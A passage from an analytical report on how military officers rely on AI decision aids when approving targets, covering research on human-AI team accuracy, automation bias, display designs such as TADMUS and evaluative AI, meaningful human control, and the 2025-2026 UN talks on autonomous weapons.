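| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who judged hotel reviews with an AI's help scored 69%. They would have scored 73% if they had accepted every answer it gave, so they rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review is least effective on the tasks where the AI outperforms people the most.

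Stronger models have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The losses have not clearly grown, since this figure's margin of error overlaps with the earlier one's. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work, and the experiments varied widely.

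The dermatology trial fits the same pattern, since physicians with the language model did better than physicians alone but worse than the model.

Vaccaro and her co-authors found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this. In the 2026 analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

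These averages are not an argument for letting the machine decide unless the score captures everything that matters. A simple count of errors leaves out some of what matters for an officer with a high L.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A headquarters can easily count how often its officers agree with a machine, because it doesn't need to know who was right. That is also why the figure reveals so little. Suppose three officers each review the same 100 buildings, and the machine is right about 90 of them:

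| Officer | Agrees with the machine | Wrong answers she overrules | Right answers she overrules | Her final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% |
| C | 90% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80% |

B and C agree with the machine equally often, but B catches all of its mistakes and C adds ten of her own. A may have checked every building carefully and missed the errors, or approved all 100 without looking. Even a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a machine that is right 99% of the time. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that human control is good or bad.

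Researchers do better by recording a person's answer before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Many of the newer ones use a pair of measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right. It is the share in which she switches to the right answer.
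- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her answer.

Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, since these don't show whether the person would follow advice she disagreed with. In the dermatology trial, physicians gave 48 right answers before seeing a wrong one from the model. They kept 31 of those right answers, so their relative self-reliance was about 65%.

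Neither measure alone shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switches in 70% of disagreements, without any idea who is right, scores 70% and 30%. When there are only two possible answers, the scores add up to more than 100% only if the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

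These measures have limits in a headquarters. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, and the measures treat all errors as equally bad. They also require someone to establish the right answer, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect will make automation bias hard to prove in law. After a strike, the rubble may not show whether a building was a barracks, so the army would have to use these measures in exercises, where it knows the right answer.

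### Groups and institutions

Adding a second reviewer may not help catch an aid's errors. In Skitka's training experiment, 48 pairs of students caught no more of them than 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so distraction may explain the result as well as a sense of shared responsibility does, though real staff are busy with other work too.

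Larger groups can fall into groupthink, in which members keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all see the same score of 90%, each may assume from the others' silence that they have checked it.

An organisation's procedures can also cause over-reliance. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Training operators to be more sceptical would achieve little if their orders still required them to trust the machine.

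Over a longer period, people may lose the skill they need to check a machine. The closest evidence is a 2023 study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, in which people classified items with help from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors on their own, and the number didn't fall as they continued. They seem to have learned a bad rule, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The 2026 meta-analysis doesn't establish how AI affects skills over time.

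Loss of skill could make a machine look better. The officer who classified 80% of buildings correctly on her own needed recommendations that were right 70% of the time to break even. If her unaided accuracy fell to 70% and her accuracy with advice stayed the same, the break-even reliability would drop to 50%. The army would see a larger benefit from its software only because its officers had become worse at classifying buildings without it.

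Officers may also hesitate to overrule a machine even when they have good reason to. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in about 69% of those cases. A commander who reviews these cases will see that most were mistakes and may discourage all overruling, even by the officer who has just noticed a wall that isn't in the machine's file.

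## Forms of advice between an answer and a recommendation

Designers have tried to make it easier for an officer to overrule a machine when she has good reason, either by displaying the evidence on both sides or by making her commit to a judgment before she sees the machine's answer. The US Navy tried displaying both sides in the 1990s, after two of its warships had made opposite mistakes.

### One radar track, two readings

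In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark decided an approaching aircraft was no threat, but it attacked and killed members of his crew. A year later the commander of the Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a threat and shot it down. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that radar data are often consistent with both a hostile and a harmless aircraft. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many fly in between. A pilot who ignores radio warnings may be attacking, may only want to harass the ship, or may lack the equipment to receive them. Officers have to combine about a dozen such clues, often for several aircraft at once.

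*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the prototype that came out of this research. They preferred status displays, which describe the situation, to command displays, which recommend a response, as Sarter and Schroeder later did for pilots dealing with ice. An officer who receives only a command has to work out what situation would justify it.

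One panel, called "basis for assessment", showed whether the system classified a track as a threat or a non-threat. Below that it listed the supporting evidence, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and an officer who saw this could send a friendly aircraft to look. Other panels went beyond answers. They ranked tracks by priority and showed the ship's preplanned responses, with the earliest and latest times each would work.

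*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a simulator test of an early version with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. Teams using the prototype picked out significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and they more often took timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim their radar at more tracks, actions that can provoke the other side.

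The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the gains may have come from clearer graphics rather than the list of evidence for and against. Officers mostly looked at the quick graphical panels. They said that "basis for assessment" helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, though this rating is the opinion of experienced people and not a count of attacks avoided.

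### Evidence for each hypothesis

The computer scientist Tim Miller turned a similar idea into a general method, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. The system filters out unlikely hypotheses, suggests new ones, or does both.
2. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine.
3. The system shows the evidence for and against it, or compares it with a rival hypothesis.
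4. The person examines as many others as she likes and then decides.

Miller drew on research showing that experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for points for and against each remaining option. A system that opens with its own conclusion interrupts this process.

The system needs some way to measure how strongly each fact counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called weight of evidence:

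weight = log [ P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | hypothesis is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For the building beside the naval base, the wall and street gate lowered the chance that it was military from 90% to 60%, so the odds fell from 9 to 1.5. Such a wall and gate must be six times as likely at a civilian building as at a military one, and their weight is log(1/6), or about −1.8. An officer could see this weight without seeing the machine's total.

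Researchers in this field usually call the machine's conclusion a "recommendation", even when it is only a classification such as "high price". Under the definition from decision theory, such a classification is an answer. Their experiments therefore test whether people should see the machine's conclusion about the facts, and provide less evidence on whether a machine should recommend an action.

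Le and colleagues asked 302 non-experts to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. By design, the model was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Disagreed with right verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verdict and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the verdict hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

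Giving people evidence on every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. People took roughly 18 minutes in all three groups. But the model was wrong half of the time, which gives an advantage to any design that makes people follow it less. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the gain in accuracy would disappear once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even assuming that everyone who rejected a wrong verdict then chose the right price.

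Evidence can also mislead as badly as a verdict. In a follow-up with 95 people, the right answer for one house was a high price, but the evidence pointed clearly to a medium one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, some saw the model's probability, some saw evidence on both sides, some saw both the probability and the evidence, and some could click to open the evidence. This last group came closest to Miller's proposal. It had the worst average score and the group that saw only the probability had the best, although the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. Only 63% of the people who had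 to click opened the evidence on both sides every time. The clicking group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the group that saw only the probability. Since the probability was also an answer rather than a recommendation, the experiment doesn't support telling people what to do.

Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample (75%), close to the accuracy at which the advantage in the house-price experiment would disappear. This may explain part of the disagreement, though the two tasks differed in other ways.

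### The same accuracy with different mistakes

The kind of mistake people make can change even when their accuracy doesn't. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. People's accuracy did not differ significantly whether they had no AI, saw its verdict, or could only explore evidence.

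Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people demanded before they said yes. Their measure, from signal detection theory, is

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people say yes on weaker evidence. Compared with unaided people, those who saw a verdict had a c that was lower by 0.19, and those who saw a verdict with an explanation had one that was lower by 0.34. With evidence alone the difference was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

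Such a shift could matter a great deal in targeting. Suppose an officer reviews 100 buildings, half of them military. She correctly identifies 40 of the military buildings and mistakes 10 of the civilian ones for military. If her c falls by 0.34 and her ability to tell the two apart doesn't change, she will correctly identify 44 military buildings and mistake 15 civilian ones. Her accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, but she wrongly approves 50% more civilian buildings.

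The experiment doesn't show that a lower threshold is always worse, because unaided participants were very reluctant to accept a theme (c = 1.16) and the verdicts pushed them towards a more balanced standard. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowledge had no effect on c. People who judged for themselves from evidence alone also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a verdict.

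People can consider evidence without slowing down if the system helps them find the right piece. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for security analysts, who decide whether an alert on a computer network is a real intrusion and of what kind. The assistant learns which information analysts consulted in earlier cases, such as packet counts, and suggests what to look at for a new alert. It then shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion without choosing one. In a test with 13 non-experts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

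The test was small, and the assistant had learned from simulated analysts because records of real ones are scarce. A system that learns where people usually look will also direct the next person to the same places, so if earlier officers never compared the old and new photographs, it won't suggest that she compare them.

### Why explanations often fail

A simpler design gives the verdict along with the reasons for it. According to Le and colleagues, earlier studies found that explanations make people more likely to accept a verdict whether or not it is right, so people do better when the machine is right and worse when it is wrong.

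One cause is that an explanation usually gives reasons for only one conclusion. A system that has wrongly classified a school as a barracks can still cite the old file and the naval base next door. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's actual decision process, which gives users unwarranted confidence.

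Even an explanation of a machine's faults can reassure people. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which participants knew that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it.

People may also read an AI's explanation instead of the evidence. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online workers each checked eight claims with an AI's help. They all saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two source documents on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither. The workers then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

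People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates, but it did affect how much people read. Among those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Still, only three people opened none. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, people clicked 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the photographs one click away on the officer's own screen might therefore help more than a paragraph describing them. The experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them.

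Stated certainty had a stronger effect than explanations. People used 63% of verdicts when the AI's certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, which made the percentage useless for judging whether to believe a verdict. Showing an officer "90%" helps her only if someone has checked that about nine in ten buildings with that score are military.

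### Committing before the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept advice. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested such designs in 2021, and Le and colleagues describe three of them. In the first, people see the advice only when they ask for it. In the second, they give their own answer, then see the machine's and may change theirs. In the third, they wait 30 seconds for the advice.

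These forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but according to Kornowicz they did not improve people's overall performance compared with ordinary explanations. That suggests people also rejected more good advice. People trusted the forcing designs less too, and they will press their managers to remove a design they distrust.

In the second design, the person makes a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and the effects on experts are mixed. Le and colleagues report that people who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident, but anchor on it more. When radiologists judged first, they became less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. Similarly, an officer who has already entered "military" may defend that answer against a correct warning.

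Making a first judgement also does not reliably stop people from abandoning a correct one. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. In another experiment, players of a trust game judged from a partner's record whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he very probably would not, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI.

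### Unranked options and opposing arguments

A system can also list possibilities without choosing between them. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a list that should contain the correct answer a set share of the time, such as 95%. The list gets longer as the system becomes less certain, so an officer who sees "barracks or school" knows the system can't rule out either. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment in which such lists helped people classify images more accurately.

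The list still depends on a threshold. A system that gives the building a 90% chance of being military might show both possibilities if the list has to include the right answer 95% of the time, but only "military" if 90% is enough. Lists of actions have helped people less than lists of facts. In the sepsis trial, physicians who saw two or three treatments to consider did hardly any better than those without AI.

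After one system has generated an argument that the building is military, a second could search the same records for the best argument that it is civilian. This would counter the one-sidedness of explanations, but the second system must be able to report that it found nothing. If it produces a fluent objection for all 60 sites, the officer learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge 60 arguments on their merits. She might also give a weak argument the same weight as a strong one because they take up equal space on the screen.

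### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues have both moral and practical reasons for wanting an opposing case to be shown. They regard an officer who never looks at the photographs as negligent. If she sees the wall and follows the machine anyway, they call it deference, because she has given the machine's judgement more authority than her own.

They think deference can undermine a person's autonomy. For example, a radiologist acts against his own belief if he sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker and thinks it needs investigation, but discharges the patient because the software labelled it benign. They concede that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure and sincerely thinks the software is more likely to be right, unless he keeps trusting it after repeated errors.

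Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that someone who makes a life-and-death decision owes the people affected reasons that concern their case. An officer who says "I saw the wall, but the system is usually right" has given a reason about the system but none about the building. They find this more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the officer was there to exercise judgement.

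I think this goes too far when the machine is better, because its record is also evidence about the building. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system far outperforms people at something people can't check. Their argument is strongest when the officer knows something the record doesn't cover, such as the new wall.

They propose two remedies. A reflection machine gives no verdict and instead asks questions, such as why the system reached its conclusion, what else could explain the data, and what the system has overlooked. A defeater is a built-in warning about a particular output. An undercutting defeater challenges the data behind that output, while a rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion.

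People could defer to reflection machines too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a question gives the user no conclusion to accept. But a question still directs attention, and an officer who has answered three questions about the age of the file may feel that she has checked everything. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that answering questions could become a formality, and they suggest follow-up questions that users can't predict. Too many defeaters could also overload people or teach them to click past every warning. The researchers report no trial of either remedy, and they intend both for tasks without severe time pressure.

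### Three screens for the same building

An evaluative AI system would let the officer choose "military" or "civilian" and examine it. For "military", her screen might read:

> For: the file lists the building as a barracks, and it is next to the naval base.
> Against: a wall now separates the building from the base, and a gate opens onto the street.
> Unknown: who has used the building in the past seven years.

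A system that makes her judge first would show the file and the photographs, and ask for her own estimate before giving its own. If she entered 90%, it would continue:

> Your estimate: 90%. System's estimate: 60%.
> Main difference: the new wall and the street gate.
> Keep your estimate or change it?

Defeaters could accompany a recommendation that another program had made from the old file:

> The recommended action is to strike. The data may be unreliable because the file is seven years old, and the new wall and gate suggest civilian use, which is evidence against a strike. You can accept the recommendation, reject it or request a new check.

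The three designs fail differently if the software overlooks the wall. The evaluative screen would show two points in favour of military use and none against, which would look like a thorough review. The defeater screen would lose its rebuttal but keep its warning about the file, because the warning depends only on a date. The screen that asks for her estimate gives her a reason to study the photographs, and she might spot the wall herself, but it doesn't help her if she copies her estimate from the file.

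All three would slow her down. If weighing evidence added 20 seconds per site, about the difference Benk and Miller measured, 60 sites would take an extra 20 minutes.

It is hard to predict how officers would use these screens. Among the trials that showed people evidence on both sides, only the Navy's tested serving officers, and it is 30 years old. Most of the others paid members of the public to judge house prices, incomes or word puzzles, where a mistake cost them at most a bonus of a few pounds. Officers might read the evidence more carefully because lives depend on it, or skip it because they are tired and have 59 other sites to review.

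The naval officers in the TADMUS test found panels full of text harder to use than graphical ones, and relied on the quick panels for most of their work. A headquarters could do the same by requiring the full list of evidence only where the records conflict. If that applied to ten of the 60 sites, the extra time would fall to about three minutes. But the software would then determine which buildings get a careful look, and if it had missed the wall, it would report no conflict.

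## What makes human control meaningful, and what the rules require

None of these screens helps an officer who has no time to read it, or whose commander expects her to approve whatever appears on it. She needs what lawyers and campaigners usually call meaningful human control, which means having the knowledge, time, authority and ability to determine the outcome, and having to answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Most of the rules that came out of that debate cover only weapons that fire by themselves, so they usually don't apply to an officer who approves targets from a list.

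### Where the phrase comes from

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 at Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. He was calling on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons, and he wanted efforts to ban them to focus on defining such control over individual attacks. Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, notes that the group only briefly described what this control would involve.

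In 2018 two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave the phrase a theory. They started from an older account of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They arrived at two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank.
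- Tracing: at least one person connected with the system must have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

Suppose the officer deciding about the building beside the naval base would never strike a place that children use. Software that ranks the building 14th whether or not children walk through the gate doesn't track her reason. If nobody in the headquarters knows about the gate, tracing also fails, because nobody understands what the strike would do. Tracking can hold without tracing. Software that drops every site where cameras show children would track her reason even if she knew nothing about this gate.

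Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires, or adjust to all the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

### Five conditions that someone can check

An inspector visiting a headquarters can't observe whether software tracks moral reasons. She can check five more concrete conditions:

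| Condition | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Ask the officer why the building is on the list, how old the file is and what the software tends to get wrong |
| Time | Compare the time she had with the time it takes to open and read the evidence |
| Authority to refuse | Read her orders, and find out what happened to the last officer who refused |
| Ability to change the outcome | Follow a target that she rejected and confirm that nobody struck it |
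| Responsibility | Find the name of the person who must answer for the strike, recorded before it happened |

Knowledge and responsibility come from the tracing condition. The ability to change the outcome is a practical substitute for tracking, since a person who can stop a strike can act on reasons that don't affect the software's output. She also needs time and authority to use the other three. All five are necessary, and more of one doesn't make up for the lack of another, so an expert who has studied the building for a week still has no control over the strike if the missile left an hour ago.

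Official bodies have made similar lists. Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. It does not list time and authority to refuse separately, perhaps because it concerns weapons that act after someone has switched them on. Time and authority matter more when a person has to approve each target.

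A British parliamentary committee's September 2026 report on human rights and AI came closer to addressing the problem of advice. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wanted the reviewer of an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

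### Three officers

Three hypothetical officers show how the conditions work. The first approves all 60 sites on her list in ten minutes. The second launches an autonomous weapon against enemy tanks without approving individual targets, after limiting it to one valley, one hour and four engagements. The third reads every file and has a written right to refuse, but has never used that right.

| Condition | Approves every item | Sets limits in advance | May refuse but never has |
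| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Almost none about any site | Good on the valley and the weapon, none on each target | Good |
| Time | Ten seconds per site | As long as she needed before launch | Enough |
| Authority to refuse | On paper | Yes, before launch | On paper |
| Ability to change the outcome | Yes | Before launch, and afterwards only if she can recall the weapon | Yes |
| Responsibility | Her name is on approvals that she can't explain | Clear | Clear if she was really free to refuse |

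The first officer has the weakest control of the three, although she is the only one who personally approved 60 targets in a night. She could have stopped any strike, but she had no reason to stop one rather than another.

The second officer can have real control over strikes she never sees, as long as the valley stays as she understood it. If a column of refugees with tractors enters it after 20 minutes, her knowledge is out of date, and she can do nothing about it unless she can recall the weapon. Limits set in advance therefore give the most control when the mission is short, the area is empty and few civilian objects resemble the target.

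The third officer is the hardest to judge, because there may have been nothing on her lists that deserved a refusal. If 10% of the items are wrong, the chance that a list of 60 contains no errors is 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰), so approving every item would be strong evidence that something had failed. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 55%, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, it is 94%. An inspector therefore needs to know the system's error rate to draw any conclusion from the officer's record.

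The inspector should also ask what consequences an operator would face for refusing a recommendation. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame, while one who follows it into a mistake can blame the AI. An operator who has noticed this may approve a target she doubts, even though her orders allow her to reject it. Planting wrong items in an exercise would show whether she uses that authority, but only if the exercise carries some of the same risks to her career.

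### Asking too much or too little

Wood argues that some definitions of meaningful human control are so strict that they are a "ban in disguise". If a person must take part in every individual attack, no weapon that selects its own targets after launch can qualify. Some campaigners accept this openly, including Human Rights Watch, which argued in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee such control. But Wood points out that the same standard would prohibit missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, which armies have used for years and often work with no human in or on the loop. It could even exclude a non-autonomous munition that splits into several warheads, if each hit counts as an attack.

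Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too strict. His example is an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but it is still under its owner's control, and the owner is at fault if he forgets to change the setting. Wood argues that international law likewise has never required a weapon to track reasons, because it places its duties on the people who use weapons.

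Other accounts ask too little. Wood agrees that an operator who presses a button without understanding the situation or the machine is not meaningfully in control. He places control in what the researcher Sean Welsh calls the policy loop, where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and not in the firing loop, where the weapon carries them out. People can restrict a weapon in several ways:

- Hardware: a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away.
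- Place and time: a commander can send the weapon where civilians are absent, or when they are.
- Target parameters: she can choose which signals the weapon must detect before it fires.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and use it near farms only at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still operating.

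This account of the officer who sets limits in advance is persuasive, but Wood's definition of meaningful control may be too weak. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it criminally. On that view, someone can have control without knowing who will die, so a rule that required only control would not protect the people below. The five conditions exclude the blind shooter because he lacks knowledge. Wood can reply that control is only a minimum and that other laws forbid reckless shooting. He also assumes that commanders act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn new behaviour during a mission.

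Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. By this distinction, a weapon that fires by itself may extend human will more faithfully than software that only advises. The anti-tank weapon in the valley carries out its commander's choices about targets, place and time. A ranked target list with a hidden L, the harm of a wrongful strike relative to the benefit of a correct one, replaces a choice that the officer should have made.

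### Extending control to advice

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person's power to reject an AI's advice is often only formal. Their earlier work on autonomous weapons gave people three roles: acting as a fail-safe who catches the machine's failures, being accountable for the decision, and ensuring that a moral agent makes it. They consider the fail-safe role especially important when AI gives advice, because AI can make visual errors that a person would easily avoid, and its reasoning is often too opaque to check quickly. But the person can't catch those errors if she is short of time or overloaded, or if her superiors reward her for approving targets.

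They took a requirement that the ICRC proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021 and wrote a parallel one for decision support. People who receive advice must be in a position to do four things:

1. Assess whether the system has read the data correctly.
2. Form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations.
3. Evaluate what acting on its output is likely to do in the real world.
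4. Filter its information and advice.

This requirement covers answers as well as recommendations. An officer who reads "90% military" hasn't been told what to do, but she still needs a way to find out that the number comes from a seven-year-old file. A screen that shows only "strike" is worse, because it gives her nothing to assess.

Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures to put the requirement into practice. Designers should slow the process at high-stakes points, warn users when they are likely to rely too much on the machine, and avoid giving them too much information. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to operation. Training should correct exaggerated beliefs about AI and teach officers to notice when they accept advice only because it confirms what they already thought.

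The evidence for these measures is uneven. Training only partly helped Skitka's students. Planners can easily slow the process when they have a day to prepare a strike, but may be unable to when they have a minute. Clear responsibility gives someone a reason to find out how the system fails, but it doesn't help the person at the screen notice a failure when it happens.

The requirement also covers only whether people are "in a position" to assess the system, not whether they actually assess it. Unlike the officer who approved 60 sites in ten minutes, an officer who had all night was in that position, even if they approved every site without opening a single photograph. To find out whether officers use the time and information they have, an army needs logs and planted errors that test whether officers notice them, as well as good screens.

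### The United Nations text

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The government experts who meet under it replaced "meaningful human control" in their drafts with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Wood, they probably did so because some states thought the original phrase had become too political.

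GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December that year, treated such judgement and control as necessary for using autonomous weapons lawfully. It listed measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
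- Make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time or can disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A commander could satisfy every item without seeing any target, as the officer with the valley did. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the experts' chair had raised this possibility by asking whether "context-appropriate" acknowledges that people sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

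The draft also asked states to reduce automation bias as far as possible. This is odd because the draft covered only weapons that act without anyone approving their targets. With those weapons, the bias can affect only the people who set the limits, supervise the weapon or decide to use it. The draft did not cover the officer with the target list, who faces the bias 60 times a night.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, replacing the phrase once more, this time with "control and human judgment". The word order matters because "human" now comes after "control". In a statement to the experts that week, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged them to link "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted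 the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions of the report. The final version also no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas the draft covered international law in general. These cuts weaken two of the five conditions, because commanders need predictable and explainable weapons to know what they are launching, and investigators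 need traceable ones to establish who was responsible.

Part of the knowledge condition survived. The experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the same meeting, Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. A requirement for human control would constrain states very little if each could define it for itself.

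### When analysis software becomes part of a weapon

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An officer's approval counts as intervention on any ordinary reading, so software that only advises her does not fit this description.

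The boundary is less clear in a network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". This excluded equipment that helps a weapon without being necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it because sensors, analysis software and weapons can operate together in loose combinations that change from hour to hour. For example, one drone might photograph a vehicle, a program elsewhere might classify it, and whichever weapon is nearest might fire.

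The same target-recognition program could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon when its output goes straight to an armed drone, but ordinary decision support when its output goes to an officer. Sari adds that the definition depends on what a combination is capable of, so the program might count as part of an autonomous weapon even if nobody has connected it to an armed drone yet. States might then have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons. He thinks it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

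A broad reading would help in one way, because lawyers would examine advisory software before anyone used it and might ask how old its files are. But they would be examining it as a component of a weapon, so they would have no particular reason to test how officers react to its recommendations.

### Two more years of talks

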